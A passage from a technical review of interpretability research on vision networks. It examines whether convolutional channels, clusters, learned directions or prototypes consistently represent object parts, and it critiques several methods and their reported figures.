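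Images that activate a channel moderately may also show associations that are not apparent in the images that activate it most strongly. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan, 2024) demonstrated this for a network's output units, but on a synthetic dataset.

### The Polysemanticity Index

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) tried to measure how polysemantic each channel is. They studied the last two of ResNet-50's four stages (which they call layer 3 and layer 4), using photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller dataset derived from ImageNet. For each channel, they took the 50 patches that activated it most and converted each patch into a vector with CLIP, the network trained on images with captions.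 They then used a standard algorithm to sort the vectors into two to five clusters.

The index combines three scores:

- **S** measures how well separated the clusters are. If a patch's average distance is a to the rest of its own cluster and b to the nearest other cluster, its score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, and S is the average over all patches.
- **Q** measures how closely the clusters match the class labels of the photographs.
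- **D** measures how much better each cluster's best-matching phrase fits than its second-best, according to CLIP.

Gupta and Kumar compared each score with the scores from randomised data and converted the difference to a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is far above chance. The index is the product of the three results, so a channel at chance on all three gets 0.125.

Channels in layer 4 had clearly higher indices than those in layer 3, with a median above layer 3's 75th percentile. The patches for one high-index channel in layer 4 fell into two groups of similar size, column-like structures and foliage. A channel that always responded to dog faces had a lower index.

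The randomised data for S are a problem. Gupta and Kumar made them by rotating all of a channel's vectors together in a random direction, which leaves every distance between the vectors unchanged. S depends only on those distances, so it should be the same before and after the rotation, and every channel should score at chance level.

Yet they report that S alone distinguished real channels in layer 4 from randomised ones perfectly, with a score of 1.000, where guessing gives 0.5. The procedure they describe can't produce that result. Their code may have done something else, or the clustering algorithm may have given slightly different answers from different random starts. In either case, the comparison doesn't show that the patches form real clusters. The algorithm will divide any cloud of points into groups, and even a single round cloud gets an S above zero. A more useful comparison would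 cluster 50 points drawn from one cloud with the same overall spread.

For Q they shuffled the cluster labels, which is a sound test of whether the clusters match the classes. But a channel that responded only to dogs' faces could pass this test, because CLIP might put the beagles in one cluster and the poodles in another. It could also score well on D, since the formula doesn't compare one cluster's phrase with another's. The difference between the layers may therefore mean only that the strongest patches in layer 4 are easier to sort by class and to name, not that its channels respond to more unrelated things.

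The index also depends heavily on details of the method. Rankings from 40 patches per channel had a correlation of only 0.42 with rankings from 50, even though all 40 were among the 50. When Gupta and Kumar used a different text encoder for D, the new scores had a correlation of about 0.21 with the original ones. They acknowledge that they may miss polysemanticity at moderate activations because they look only at top patches.

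In their most direct experiment, they took ten layer-4 channels with high indices, replaced the image patch that activated the channel most, and measured the change in activation. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the channel's typical range. Placing the same patch at a different location made almost no difference at the original position. A patch chosen for an unrelated channel lowered the activation, and so did a patch from the channel's other cluster.

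Gupta and Kumar take this as evidence that the clusters really cause the channel's activation. However, the result for the other cluster is odd if the channel is simply polysemantic. Those patches were also among the channel's 50 strongest, so if it responds to both columns and foliage, it should respond strongly to either. Perhaps the surroundings matter, and foliage in the middle of a building no longer has the effect it had among trees.

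### Splitting a channel by what drives it

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, also sort a channel's strongest images into groups, but by the route through which each image activates the channel. The idea is close to that of Hesse and colleagues, except that it needs no class labels. For each of the 100 images that activate channel k most, they calculate the contribution of every channel i in the layer below:

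Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

Here A is an activation, and the second term is how much channel k's activation would change if channel i changed slightly. Each of the 100 images gives one list of contributions, and a clustering algorithm divides these lists into two groups. Each group represents a "virtual" channel, but the network itself is unchanged.

They applied this to the second-to-last layer of ResNets with 34, 50 and 101 layers. One channel's images separated into printed letters and orcas, and another's into badgers and the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. To judge the groups, they cropped each image to the region that activated the channel and compared the crops using CLIP. The crops were more alike within groups, and more different between groups, when images were grouped by route than when they were grouped by clustering the layer's activations.

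In ResNet-50, dividing a channel's images into two groups made a large difference for only a few hundred of the layer's 2,048 channels. This count comes from clustering the CLIP vectors of crops from only the top 100 images, so it leaves out channels whose second meaning appears only at lower activations.

Some channels that appear to respond to several different things may follow a single pattern. Channel 271 in ResNet-50 seems to respond to triangular shapes, including those in toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP puts the windmills and the dogs in separate groups because they are different objects, but Dreyer and colleagues consider them examples of the same feature. Another channel responds to lines that spread out from a centre, and CLIP also tends to group its images by the object they show.

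This is the best evidence so far for unnamed patterns, and it also casts doubt on any method that judges polysemanticity with CLIP, including Gupta and Kumar's. Routes can mislead too. For a few channels, many of the top images came from one class, such as lacewings, and these images formed their own group because their routes were so alike. Neither Hesse and colleagues nor Dreyer and colleagues tested AlexNet, so it is still unknown whether the wheel, leg and paw channel has one route or three.

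Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, replace the original unit with one subunit for each such group. They divide each incoming weight among the subunits. If a lower unit contributes mainly to one group, that group's subunit gets the whole weight. If no group clearly dominates, all the subunits get equal shares. The shares add up to the original weight, so the sum of the subunits equals the original activation and the network's output does not change. The algorithm determines the number of groups and leaves a unit whole if it finds only one.

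Bağcı and colleagues ran their main test on DINOv2, a *transformer*, which splits an image into small patches and passes information among them instead of sliding filters over it. In one configuration, the algorithm split 673 of the 768 units in a late layer. That share is far larger than in ResNet-50, where a few hundred of 2,048 were split, but the networks and methods differ too much for a direct comparison. Bağcı and colleagues also used many more examples. Their main results draw on each unit's 400,000 strongest responses, out of roughly 2.5 million sampled positions.

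| Measure | Original units | Subunits |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity among the 100 strongest images | 36.2 | 64.9 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual activation | 10.5 | 34.1 |

Both measures are percentages. The second covers the whole range of activations. For each unit, the researchers choose the one concept that best explains it, use that concept to predict the unit's activation on new images, and correlate the prediction with the actual activation. Dividing the weights at random gave much worse results on both measures, so having more units does not by itself explain the gain.

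By the second measure, a single concept predicts an original unit's activation very poorly. It predicts a subunit's activation about three times better, but a correlation of 0.34 is still weak. Even after the split, a single named concept leaves most of the variation in a typical unit's response unexplained.

### Selectivity in larger models

If superposition comes from a shortage of units, larger networks might have less of it. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) found this to be true for some units but not for the rest. They studied language and vision transformers, so their "neurons" are units in transformer layers, not convolutional channels.

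In one study, researchers divided neurons by whether another model has a similar one. To compare two vision models, they ran 50,000 generated images through both and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. Two neurons match if each correlates most strongly with the other. The researchers call matched neurons *Rosetta Neurons*. Untrained networks produced very few matches.

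Across vision models with about 80 million to 5 billion parameters, the number of matched neurons R grew with the total number of neurons N as

R = c × N^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7.

With α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched neurons, so their share of the total falls by about 60 per cent.

To measure selectivity, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4, a model that can interpret images, the 20 images that most activated each neuron, with the active regions marked. They asked it whether the responses shared one coherent visual feature. At each size of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, they tested five sets of 100 matched neurons and five sets of 100 others. As model size increased, the share of neurons with one coherent feature rose among the matched neurons and fell among the others.

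Their explanation is that features compete for a limited number of neurons. They rank the features by importance and assume that the feature at rank r has importance proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Each feature has an isolation score s, which compares its own signal with the interference from other features in the neuron that represents it best. The network gains log(1 + s) from isolating a feature, multiplied by the feature's importance, but the isolation scores can add up only to a total proportional to N. The best allocation is

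s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above r₀, and zero for all the others.

Suppose β is 2 and the cut-off r₀ is 10. The most important feature then has an isolation score of 99 and the fifth most important has a score of 3, while the tenth and all later features have scores of zero and stay mixed together. The cut-off grows roughly as N^(1/β), so four times as many neurons would raise it to about 20. The fifth feature's score would rise to 15, and features 10 to 19 would begin to separate. But under the model's assumptions, a larger network also represents many more features, so the number of mixed features keeps growing.

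If convolutional networks behave in the same way, a larger one should have more channels that respond to a single thing, and the most useful parts should be among the first to get such a channel. A channel picked at random would be less likely to respond to a single thing. However, Dravid and colleagues did not test parts, and their vision results again rely on the images that activate each neuron most strongly.

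## Is a part represented by one channel or by several together?

Even if many channels each respond to several things, a network could represent each part precisely by a pattern of values across many channels. A position on a head would then have different relative channel values from a position on a paw, and no single channel would need to have a high value on every head.

### Two channels that fail separately

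Suppose two channels, A and B, both respond to heads and paws, and both respond three times as strongly in sunlight as in shade. One dog has its head in the sun and its paw in the shade, and a second dog has the reverse. These are invented values:

| Photograph | Position | Channel A | Channel B | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head, in the sun | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 1 | Paw, in the shade | 3 | 2 | −1 |
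| 2 | Head, in the shade | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | Paw, in the sun | 9 | 6 | −3 |

Channels A and B both peak on the head in the first photograph and on the paw in the second, so no threshold on either channel would accept both heads and reject both paws. But B is higher than A on both heads and lower on both paws, so the difference B − A peaks on the head in both photographs. As in the superposition example, a filter in the next layer can compute this difference, producing a channel that responds only to heads. A part can therefore be spread over two channels in one layer and have its own channel in the next.

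In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) expect such combinations because a layer has fewer channels than there are concepts to represent, the same shortage that leads to superposition. The dataset they used labels 1,197 concepts, but AlexNet's fifth layer has only 256 channels. Some concepts must therefore share channels, though common parts such as heads could still have their own.

### Clustering the channel values at each position

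Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, looked for these patterns without part labels and called them *visual concepts*. They used a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and treated six classes of vehicle separately. The method has four steps.

1. Pass cropped photographs of one class through the network up to its fourth pooling layer, which has 512 channels. At each position, collect the 512 values into one vector.
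2. Divide each vector by its length, so that only the proportions between the channels remain.
3. Sort a random sample of the vectors into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that alternately assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre and moves each centre to the average of its vectors. Then merge similar clusters. This left between 176 clusters (for cars) and 257 (for motorbikes).
4. Use each cluster centre as a detector. If the vector at some position in a new photograph is close enough to the centre, count a detection there.

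They tested the clusters on the keypoints in PASCAL3D+. They also labelled 100 kinds of part on the same six classes, because keypoints cover only a little of each object. For each keypoint or part, they compared the cluster with the highest AP against the single channel with the highest AP. For the keypoints, they also trained a classifier on the labelled vectors to estimate the best result that a method without labels could reach. The table gives the mean AP, out of 100.

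| Class | Keypoints: channel | Keypoints: cluster | Keypoints: trained classifier | Own parts: channel | Own parts: cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 38 | 45 | 58 | 36 | 53 |
| Motorbike | 35 | 45 | 56 | 53 | 67 |
| Bus | 42 | 49 | 68 | 43 | 53 |
| Bicycle | 40 | 50 | 57 | 75 | 83 |
| Train | 25 | 30 | 49 | 23 | 39 |
| Aeroplane | 26 | 30 | 53 | 28 | 37 |

The best cluster scored higher than the best single channel for 27 of the 32 keypoints and 93 of the 100 parts, though often by a modest margin. For car wheels, a single channel had an average precision (AP) of 86, and the best cluster had 92. The nose of an aeroplane was an exception, with an AP of 41 for the best channel and 21 for the best cluster.

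These scores come from a lenient test. A detection counted as correct if it was within about 56 pixels of the label, a quarter of the shorter side of the cropped photograph. The team's own labels also favoured detectors that respond to similar-looking patches, including single channels, because they defined parts partly by appearance and viewpoint, such as "nose pointing to the right" for an aeroplane. A single channel scored above 90 for six of the 13 bicycle parts.

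The comparison isn't quite even. The researchers fitted the clusters to photographs of one class, while the network learned its channels from 1,000 categories, so some of the clusters' advantage may come from this extra fitting. But they chose the best channel from 512 candidates and the best cluster from only about 200, which slightly favours the channels.

The advantage also depends on step 2. With 512 unmerged clusters, mean AP for car keypoints fell from 48 to 35 when Wang and colleagues left the vectors at their original lengths, slightly below the 38 for the best single channels. They suggest that the proportions between channels, rather than the overall strength of the response, carry the visual information.

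In the sun-and-shade example, dividing by length would let even channel B separate heads from paws on its own, with values of 0.83 on both heads and 0.55 on both paws. But when Wang and colleagues divided the real channels' values by the same lengths, the mean AP of the best channels fell only from 38 to 37. Differences in overall strength are therefore not the main reason that single channels score poorly.

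### Clusters are not one to a part either

Many clusters respond to a part only from certain viewpoints. When Wang and colleagues sorted the cars into five viewpoints and used the best viewpoint for each keypoint, mean AP rose from 45 to 67 for the clusters and from 38 to 58 for the channels. A cluster that detects headlights from the front may therefore miss them from the side.

Other clusters cover several parts that look alike. One responds to both the side and front windows of cars, and another to places where a car's side or bumper meets the ground. When the researchers let each cluster match a group of two to four parts and penalised it for missing any of them, average precision rose considerably. Some of that rise is automatic, because more detections count as correct when the group has more parts. Still, the example patches suggest that the grouped parts do look alike.

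Some of the remaining clusters respond only to background, such as the sky around aeroplanes or the tracks under trains, and others have no obvious meaning. One part usually has several clusters, most of which cover different regions of it. Wang and colleagues report that combining these clusters raised the AP by 25 points on average, so even a pattern over 512 channels often matches only a piece of a named part.

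They also judged by eye how similar each detector's patches looked, and considered about 70 per cent of the clusters visually coherent, compared with about 30 per cent of the channels. However, many clusters did not match one named part.

### Fitting weights to a labelled part

Fong and Vedaldi started from the labels instead. For each labelled concept, their method, Net2Vec, learns how much weight to give each channel in order to outline that concept. It uses the same high thresholds as Network Dissection. The prediction at each position is

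M = σ(Σₖ wₖ × 1[Aₖ > Tₖ])

The term 1[Aₖ > Tₖ] is 1 if channel k exceeds its threshold and 0 otherwise, wₖ is the learned weight, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The predicted region is where M exceeds 0.5, or equivalently where the weighted sum is positive. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on photographs that contain the concept. Setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives a single channel, so single channels and combinations can be compared directly.

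Fong and Vedaldi's main test used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and 682 concepts outlined in photographs, including parts. For each concept, they chose the best single channel on the training photographs, then compared its pooled IoU on new photographs with that of a combination of channels. The combination did at least as well as the best channel for 75.7 per cent of the concepts in the fifth layer and 91.6 per cent in the first. In networks trained with labels, the average score of the combinations was two to four times that of the best channels.

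The other 24 per cent of concepts in the fifth layer are not good evidence for single channels. A single channel is a special case of a combination, so a combination can do worse only if the fitting fails or doesn't carry over to new photographs. Fong and Vedaldi found that these concepts mostly had between 10 and 100 training photographs or covered less than 1 per cent of the image, as many object parts do.

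Fong and Vedaldi also varied the number of channels, keeping those with the largest weights and fitting again. For parts, the mean score was highest with eight channels, compared with 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. The genetic search on AlexNet, which scored combinations by AP, selected about 19 channels on average. Eight is a rough estimate of how many channels help. The score for parts fell when more were added, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to unstable training. If the fitting had worked perfectly, extra channels could not have lowered the score on the training photographs.

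A combination of channels can detect a part better than a single channel in two ways. It can subtract one channel from another to separate two parts, as B − A does, or it can add channels that each respond to some examples of a part. For example, if one channel responds to spaniels' heads and another to pugs' heads, their sum responds to both.

Pooling probably accounts for much of Net2Vec's advantage. For about 82 per cent of the concepts in the fifth layer, the channels with larger positive weights also tended to score higher on their own, as one would expect if the method mostly adds up partial detectors. Pooling is especially useful because the thresholds leave an average of less than one position per channel in each photograph, so a single channel often has no response. Fong and Vedaldi found many photographs of dogs in which the best "dog" channel had an IoU of zero, a failure that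 the pooled score does not show.

The thresholds also limit what Net2Vec can find by subtracting one channel from another. If both thresholds were 5 in the sun-and-shade example, both channels would exceed them on the sunlit head and the sunlit paw, and neither would in the shade. Net2Vec could not then distinguish heads from paws, even though B − A separates them perfectly.

Like a single channel, a combination of channels can represent more than one concept. The learned weights for "dog" and "muzzle" had a cosine similarity of 0.73. A muzzle detector built from such weights could rely partly on evidence for the whole dog.

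### Four channels for dogs' legs

Several channels can also respond to the same part while differing in which version of it they favour. Achtibat and colleagues compared activation maps in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 and grouped the channels whose maps were most alike. One group contains four channels that respond to the legs of dogs and other animals. Judging by the images in which each channel had the most relevance, they differ in the fur they prefer:

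| | Bright fur | Dark fur |
|---|---|---|
| Long hair | Channel 328 | Channel 139 |
| Short hair | Channel 282 | Channel 359 |

If these labels are right, the four channels together show both where a leg is and what kind of fur it has. Their maps are similar, so any one of them might be enough to find legs roughly, but its activation would also depend on the fur. A single channel's AP across all dogs could therefore be low, while the sum of the four might score well because most legs would strongly activate at least one of them.

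The labels are uncertain, though. For a brown, long-haired dog, the channels with high relevance were 282 and 359, both labelled as short-haired. Going by the table, it should have been channel 139. For a bright, short-haired dog, channels 328 and 282 had high relevance. Both labels match the dog's colour, but only 282's matches its hair length. The network clearly uses the four channels differently for the two dogs, but the channels may not differ by fur length. Achtibat and colleagues say only that they "might have identified" a group of leg channels that vary in brightness and leg volume.

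### Are learned directions more consistent than channels?

Much recent work finds combinations with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's vectors from a large set of directions. A direction is a set of weights over the channels, such as −1 for A and 1 for B. The autoencoder approximates the vector x at each position as

x ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_Kv_K

Here v₁ to v_K are the learned directions, and the u terms measure how strongly each one is active. Training forces nearly all the u terms to be zero at any position. Each direction, like a channel, therefore has its own map over a photograph, and researchers can test it the same way.

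The method assumes the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a network's vectors are sums over a large set of nearly perpendicular directions, each matching a concept that people can understand (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*).

The best direct comparison for convolutional networks comes from Parchami-Araghi and colleagues. They trained sparse autoencoders on B-cos networks, whose modified design let them divide every activation exactly among the pixels. In the last block of a ResNet-50, the C²-score was 0.09 for the channels and 0.37 for the directions the autoencoder learned. In the third of a DenseNet's four blocks, the scores were 0.11 and 0.39. Volunteers also rated a random sample of the directions as much easier to interpret than a random sample of the channels.

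That is a large improvement, but part of it probably comes from the number of directions. The autoencoder on the ResNet-50 had 16,384 directions, eight times the number of channels in that block, with at most 16 active at each position. As with DisParQ's larger set of concepts, having more directions can make them narrower, and a narrower direction may score higher than a channel without being any better at finding a part. A direction can also get a high C²-score without responding to an object part at all.

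Evidence from other kinds of network is less encouraging. Chiaburu and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on three image transformers and tested whether a language model could describe what each direction the autoencoders learned responds to. Given captions for small patches of five images and the direction's activation on each patch, the model proposed a common theme. A language model then used that theme to predict the activations on ten further images, five of which activated the direction strongly. The direction's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. This score did not correlate with the standard measures of autoencoder quality, and those measures did not correlate with one another. According to Chiaburu and colleagues, the evidence that such directions are interpretable is inconclusive, with some studies finding them more interpretable than the original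 units and others finding them fragile.

The directions also depend on choices made in training. *Position* (2025) notes that the directions for a concept can vary between training runs, so a direction may pick out the same part in every photograph and still be missing when the autoencoder is retrained. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that in language models, a larger autoencoder's directions often break down into combinations of a smaller one's. A "head" direction in one autoencoder might therefore be a sum of "ear" and "muzzle" directions in another, and we would have no way to tell which is the network's real unit.

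Even within one autoencoder, a part may need several directions. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of data points and derive geometric conditions for when one unit can represent it and when several are needed. Replacing channels with learned directions therefore changes the candidates for a part detector, but doesn't settle whether a part needs one or several of them.

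### What researchers can read out and what the network uses

The main objection to all these methods is that a fitted combination may show only what a researcher can read out of a layer, rather than what the network uses. In the sun-and-shade example, every filter in the next layer might add A and B instead of subtracting one from the other. The sum would be 15 for both sunlit positions and 5 for both shaded ones, so the rest of the network could not distinguish heads from paws. A researcher who fitted B − A would still have a perfect head detector.

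The classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on labelled vectors detected car keypoints with a mean AP of 58. The layer therefore contains a good deal of information about the keypoints, but the classifier is not part of VGG-16. Net2Vec's weights have the same limitation. This is less of a problem for visual concepts, because the clustering used no part labels and so could not be fitted to them. However, VGG-16 has no step that compares its vectors with the cluster centres.

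*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that, in language models, automated scores for autoencoder directions fail to separate trained networks from networks with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so a high score does not show that a direction reflects something the network learned to use.

This objection also applies to single channels, because a channel can respond to a part without affecting the output, as the comparison of activation and relevance showed. Every filter in the next layer computes a weighted sum over all the channels, so the network certainly uses combinations. It is harder to establish whether it uses the particular combination that a researcher has fitted.

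Parchami-Araghi and colleagues come closest to doing so, because they insert the autoencoder into the network. The later layers receive only the rebuilt vectors, so the output depends entirely on the learned directions. This lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 percentage points across the networks and layers they selected. Deleting the directions in order of their calculated contribution reduced the class score and the accuracy faster than deleting them in order of other importance measures. At one earlier layer, however, much of the drop came from a few directions that contributed to every decision and so are unlikely to represent object parts.

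This is good evidence that the altered network uses the directions, but weaker evidence that the original does, since another set of directions might rebuild the vectors equally well. A more direct test would remove one direction from the original network's vectors and leave the rest unchanged. To remove B − A, we would replace both channels' values at each position with their average, so the sunlit head and the sunlit paw would each have 7.5 in both channels. If the score for "dog" stayed the same across many photographs, the network would not be relying on the difference between the channels to recognise dogs, however well that difference locates their heads.

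## Can training make each channel keep to one part?

Training an ordinary classifier rewards only correct class names. A channel can therefore respond to heads in one photograph and legs in the next without harming classification, as long as the later layers can use its output. Several groups of researchers have changed the training or the network to try to make each channel respond to only one part. Most of these changes control a channel's responses within a single photograph, but consistency depends on its responses across many photographs.

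### The interpretable CNN

Zhang and colleagues introduced the *interpretable CNN* in 2017 and extended it in 2019. They took networks trained on ImageNet, such as AlexNet and VGG-16, and added a convolutional layer at the top. They then trained the networks further on photographs of animals, without using part labels. They gave a mask and an extra loss to every channel in the new layer and the one beneath it.

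Both rely on a set of templates. A map that is n positions wide has n² positions, and each position μ has a template showing what the map should look like if the part is there:

T(i, j) = τ × max(1 − 4d/n, −1)

Here d is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from position (i, j) to μ, and τ is a small constant. On a 13 by 13 map, leaving out τ, the template is 1 at μ, 0.08 three steps away, −0.23 four steps away, and −1 at seven or more steps.

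Whenever the network processes a photograph, it applies the mask by finding the channel's highest value, multiplying the map by the template centred there, and replacing negative results with zero. On a 13 by 13 map, at most 25 positions remain nonzero, all within three steps of the highest value. If a channel responds strongly to a cat's head and weakly to a distant paw, the next layer receives only the response to the head.

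The loss operates only during training. It uses one further template, negative everywhere, for photographs in which the channel should stay silent. The fit between a map x and a template T is

p(x|T) = exp(Σ x(i, j) × T(i, j)) / Z

where Z makes the fits for one template add up to 1 over all the maps. The loss is the negative of the mutual information between maps and templates:

Loss = −Σ p(T) Σ p(x|T) log(p(x|T) / p(x)), summed over templates T and maps x

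Zhang and colleagues split this loss into a constant and two terms. The first term is low if the map clearly shows whether the photograph belongs to the channel's category, which is whichever category currently activates the channel most. The second is low if the map clearly shows where the peak is. Training therefore pushes each channel to produce one compact peak in photographs of its category and not to activate in any others.

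### What the mask and the loss each contribute

On PASCAL-Part, the average share of photographs in which a channel overlapped its best-matching part with an IoU above 0.2 rose from 0.35 to 0.65 in AlexNet and from 0.50 to 0.77 in VGG-16. In their 2019 paper, Zhang and colleagues separated the effects of the mask and the loss. These results are for networks that each had to distinguish photographs of one kind of animal from other photographs. Lower location instability is better, and accuracy is in per cent.

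| Version | AlexNet: instability | AlexNet: accuracy | VGG-16: instability | VGG-16: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 95.4 | 0.139 | 98.7 |
| Extra ordinary layer | 0.136 | not given | 0.125 | not given |
| Mask only | 0.089 | 94.0 | 0.094 | 97.0 |
| Mask and loss | 0.088 | 93.9 | 0.096 | 95.4 |

Nearly all the improvement in instability occurs without the loss, and adding the loss to VGG-16 made the score very slightly worse. The mask can't move a channel's peak, so it must have improved the score by changing training and the input to the top layer.

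The loss had a clearer effect one layer down, where VGG-16's instability was 0.139 for the ordinary network, 0.134 with the mask alone and 0.126 with both. The loss also made channels more specific to one category. In a VGG-16 trained on six animals, a channel's average peak was about 12 times as high for its own category as for the others, compared with three times without the loss.

Before masking, 57 per cent of the activation in VGG-16's interpretable channels lay within the mask's range, compared with 37 per cent without the loss. The mask removed the other 43 per cent, so a masked map looks tidier than the filter's own response.

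A channel could also reach an instability near 0.09 without detecting anything. If it always peaked at the exact centre of a square photograph, it would score about 0.10 against evenly scattered landmarks. It might score lower in photographs cropped to the animal, where heads and torsos are probably less scattered.

Zhang and colleagues also inspected the channels and named the part each had learned. For horses, they labelled 75 per cent of the channels as torso. The torso usually fills the middle of the crop, so a bias towards the centre could explain much of that result. That explanation is less likely for cats, where they labelled 56 per cent of the channels as eyes and 33 per cent as nose or mouth.

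### Does one compact peak mean one part?

A channel can have a single compact peak in every photograph and still detect different parts, because the loss depends only on the numbers in the maps. Suppose a channel peaks near the top left in one photograph and near the bottom right in another. The same two maps give the same loss whether both peaks are on heads or one is on a head and the other on a paw.

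The loss encourages a channel to keep to one part only indirectly. Most photographs of a cat show its head and at least one paw, so a channel that responded to both would usually have two peaks, which the loss penalises. Because the filter has the same weights everywhere, an easy way to avoid the second peak is to stop responding to paws. But if the head is hidden, the loss still favours a peak somewhere, because the photograph is still of a cat. The mask alone does even less to keep a channel to one part, since it lets the channel respond to both and passes on whichever response is stronger.

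The loss also penalises some good part detectors, such as a channel that found both wheels of every bicycle, because its map would have two peaks. Zhang and colleagues assume that repeated shapes are more likely to be textures than parts, and that the left and right eyes can have separate channels because their surroundings differ. Their tests covered only animals, with one object in each photograph. They left out residual networks such as ResNet, whose skip connections add earlier maps to later ones and so mix the patterns of several filters in one map.

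### The cost in accuracy

With a single category, the interpretable networks were less accurate than the ordinary ones in every comparison, by between 0.2 and 3.3 percentage points. With several categories, they were always more accurate. VGG-S, a smaller relative of VGG-16, had the largest gain, from 78.2 to 86.1 per cent on six animals. Zhang and colleagues suggest that channels with clear meanings early in training make later learning easier. However, the interpretable networks had an extra layer, and the paper gives no accuracy for ordinary networks with that layer, so the layer itself may account for part of the gain.

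Interpretable networks are expected to lose some accuracy when there are many categories, because each channel serves only one category. VGG-16 has 512 channels in its last convolutional layer, about one for every two ImageNet categories. The interpretable networks were also somewhat easier to fool with deliberately altered images.

### Prototypes as parts

The original part-prototype network, ProtoPNet (2019), gives each class several prototypes. During training, it periodically ties each prototype to a patch from a training photograph. It can then explain a decision by showing that patch beside the matching patch of the new photograph.

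In their consistency test, Huang and colleagues set the box to 72 pixels and the threshold to 80 per cent, so a prototype that finds the same part in 79 per cent of photographs does not count as consistent. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) criticises both the box size and the threshold as arbitrary and recommends averaging the frequencies without a cut-off.

In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) report the following scores, in per cent, on the Caltech birds. They reused published results where they could and calculated the rest.

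| Design | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (2019) | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| ProtoTree (2021) | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| ProtoPShare (2021) | 9.9 | 58.8 |
| ProtoPool (2022) | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| PIP-Net (2023) | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| LucidPPN (2025) | 71.2 | 66.3 |
| OPAL (2026) | 50.5 | 75.9 |

Fewer than 30% of ProtoPNet's prototypes keep to one part by this test. Several designs have low stability, which fits a problem described in *ProtoQuant* (2026), where a slight change to a photograph can activate different prototypes and change the model's decision.

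Later designs do better, but some of the difference may come from the underlying network. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) cites purity scores for PIP-Net of 0.63 on a ResNet-50 and 0.92 on a small ConvNeXt.

### Channels that compete for positions

PIP-Net and OPAL are especially relevant here because each of their prototypes is a single channel. OPAL gives each class five channels, so a network for 200 bird species has 1,000. At every position, OPAL rescales the channels' values to add up to 1, so two channels can't both be close to 1 in the same place. It then compares the channels' peak values with a fixed pattern for each class, in which that class's five channels have equal values and the rest are zero.

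This pattern rewards a class for using all five channels. With the same sum of squares, five equal peaks give √5, or about 2.2, times the similarity of a single peak. Competition then makes the five channels peak at different positions. OPAL scored 1.7 on the birds with competition and 77.3 without it, on a scale from 0 (a class's channels all peak at different positions) to 100 (they all peak at the same one).

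Prototypes commonly collapse onto the same part. According to *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026), unconstrained prototypes drift towards the object's most distinctive region. The consistency score doesn't penalise this, since ten prototypes that all detected the beak would count as consistent.

OPAL's design has little effect on accuracy. With a small ConvNeXt, it classified 85.6 per cent of the birds correctly, compared with 84.2 per cent for the ordinary version, and on ImageNet it scored 76.1 per cent against 76.7. When Carretero and colleagues replaced each channel's peak with its average and removed the competition, accuracy on the birds fell by only 0.6 points, but consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3. A network can therefore classify almost equally well with less consistent channels.

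About half of OPAL's channels still fail the consistency test. Like the interpretable CNN, OPAL mainly controls where channels peak within a photograph. Its training does not directly prevent two channels for the same class from swapping parts, such as the head and the tail, from one photograph to another.

Michalski and colleagues found channels in PIP-Net that mixed parts in this way, including one that responded to both heads and wings. They used an algorithm to pick the ten most suspect channels in each of three networks and showed the channels' strongest patches to 18 people per network. Participants judged the channels inconsistent in 91.7 per cent of cases for birds, 86.1 per cent for cars and 70.6 per cent for pets. These percentages don't measure how common such channels are, because the algorithm had selected the worst ones. But the ten bird channels had an average purity of 0.84,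 so channels can score fairly high on purity and still mix parts in a way that people notice.

### Why LucidPPN scores higher

LucidPPN's consistency of 71.2 is far above the others. Carretero and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because it uses part masks in training. The masks come from PDiscoNet, a separate network that divides objects into parts, and LucidPPN's prototypes are trained to align with them.

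PDiscoNet's masks give LucidPPN information that the other designs lack. If PDiscoNet marks the head as region 3 in every photograph, a prototype trained on region 3 receives a head each time. The training then links the same part across photographs, instead of only shaping the response within each one. The consistency score partly reflects how reliably PDiscoNet divides up birds, so it is weak evidence that LucidPPN's prototypes would each keep to one part without the masks. This comparison has no score for a LucidPPN trained without them, so the size of their effect is unknown.

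### A classifier built on 3D volumes

A stronger way to link photographs is to label how each object is positioned. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (Pham, Schiele and colleagues, 2025) describes CAVE, a classifier that represents each class as a three-dimensional box with feature vectors on its surface. Training uses these pose labels to project the box onto the object in each photograph. A vector at the front left of the car box therefore learns to match the image features at the front left of every car, whichever way the car faces.

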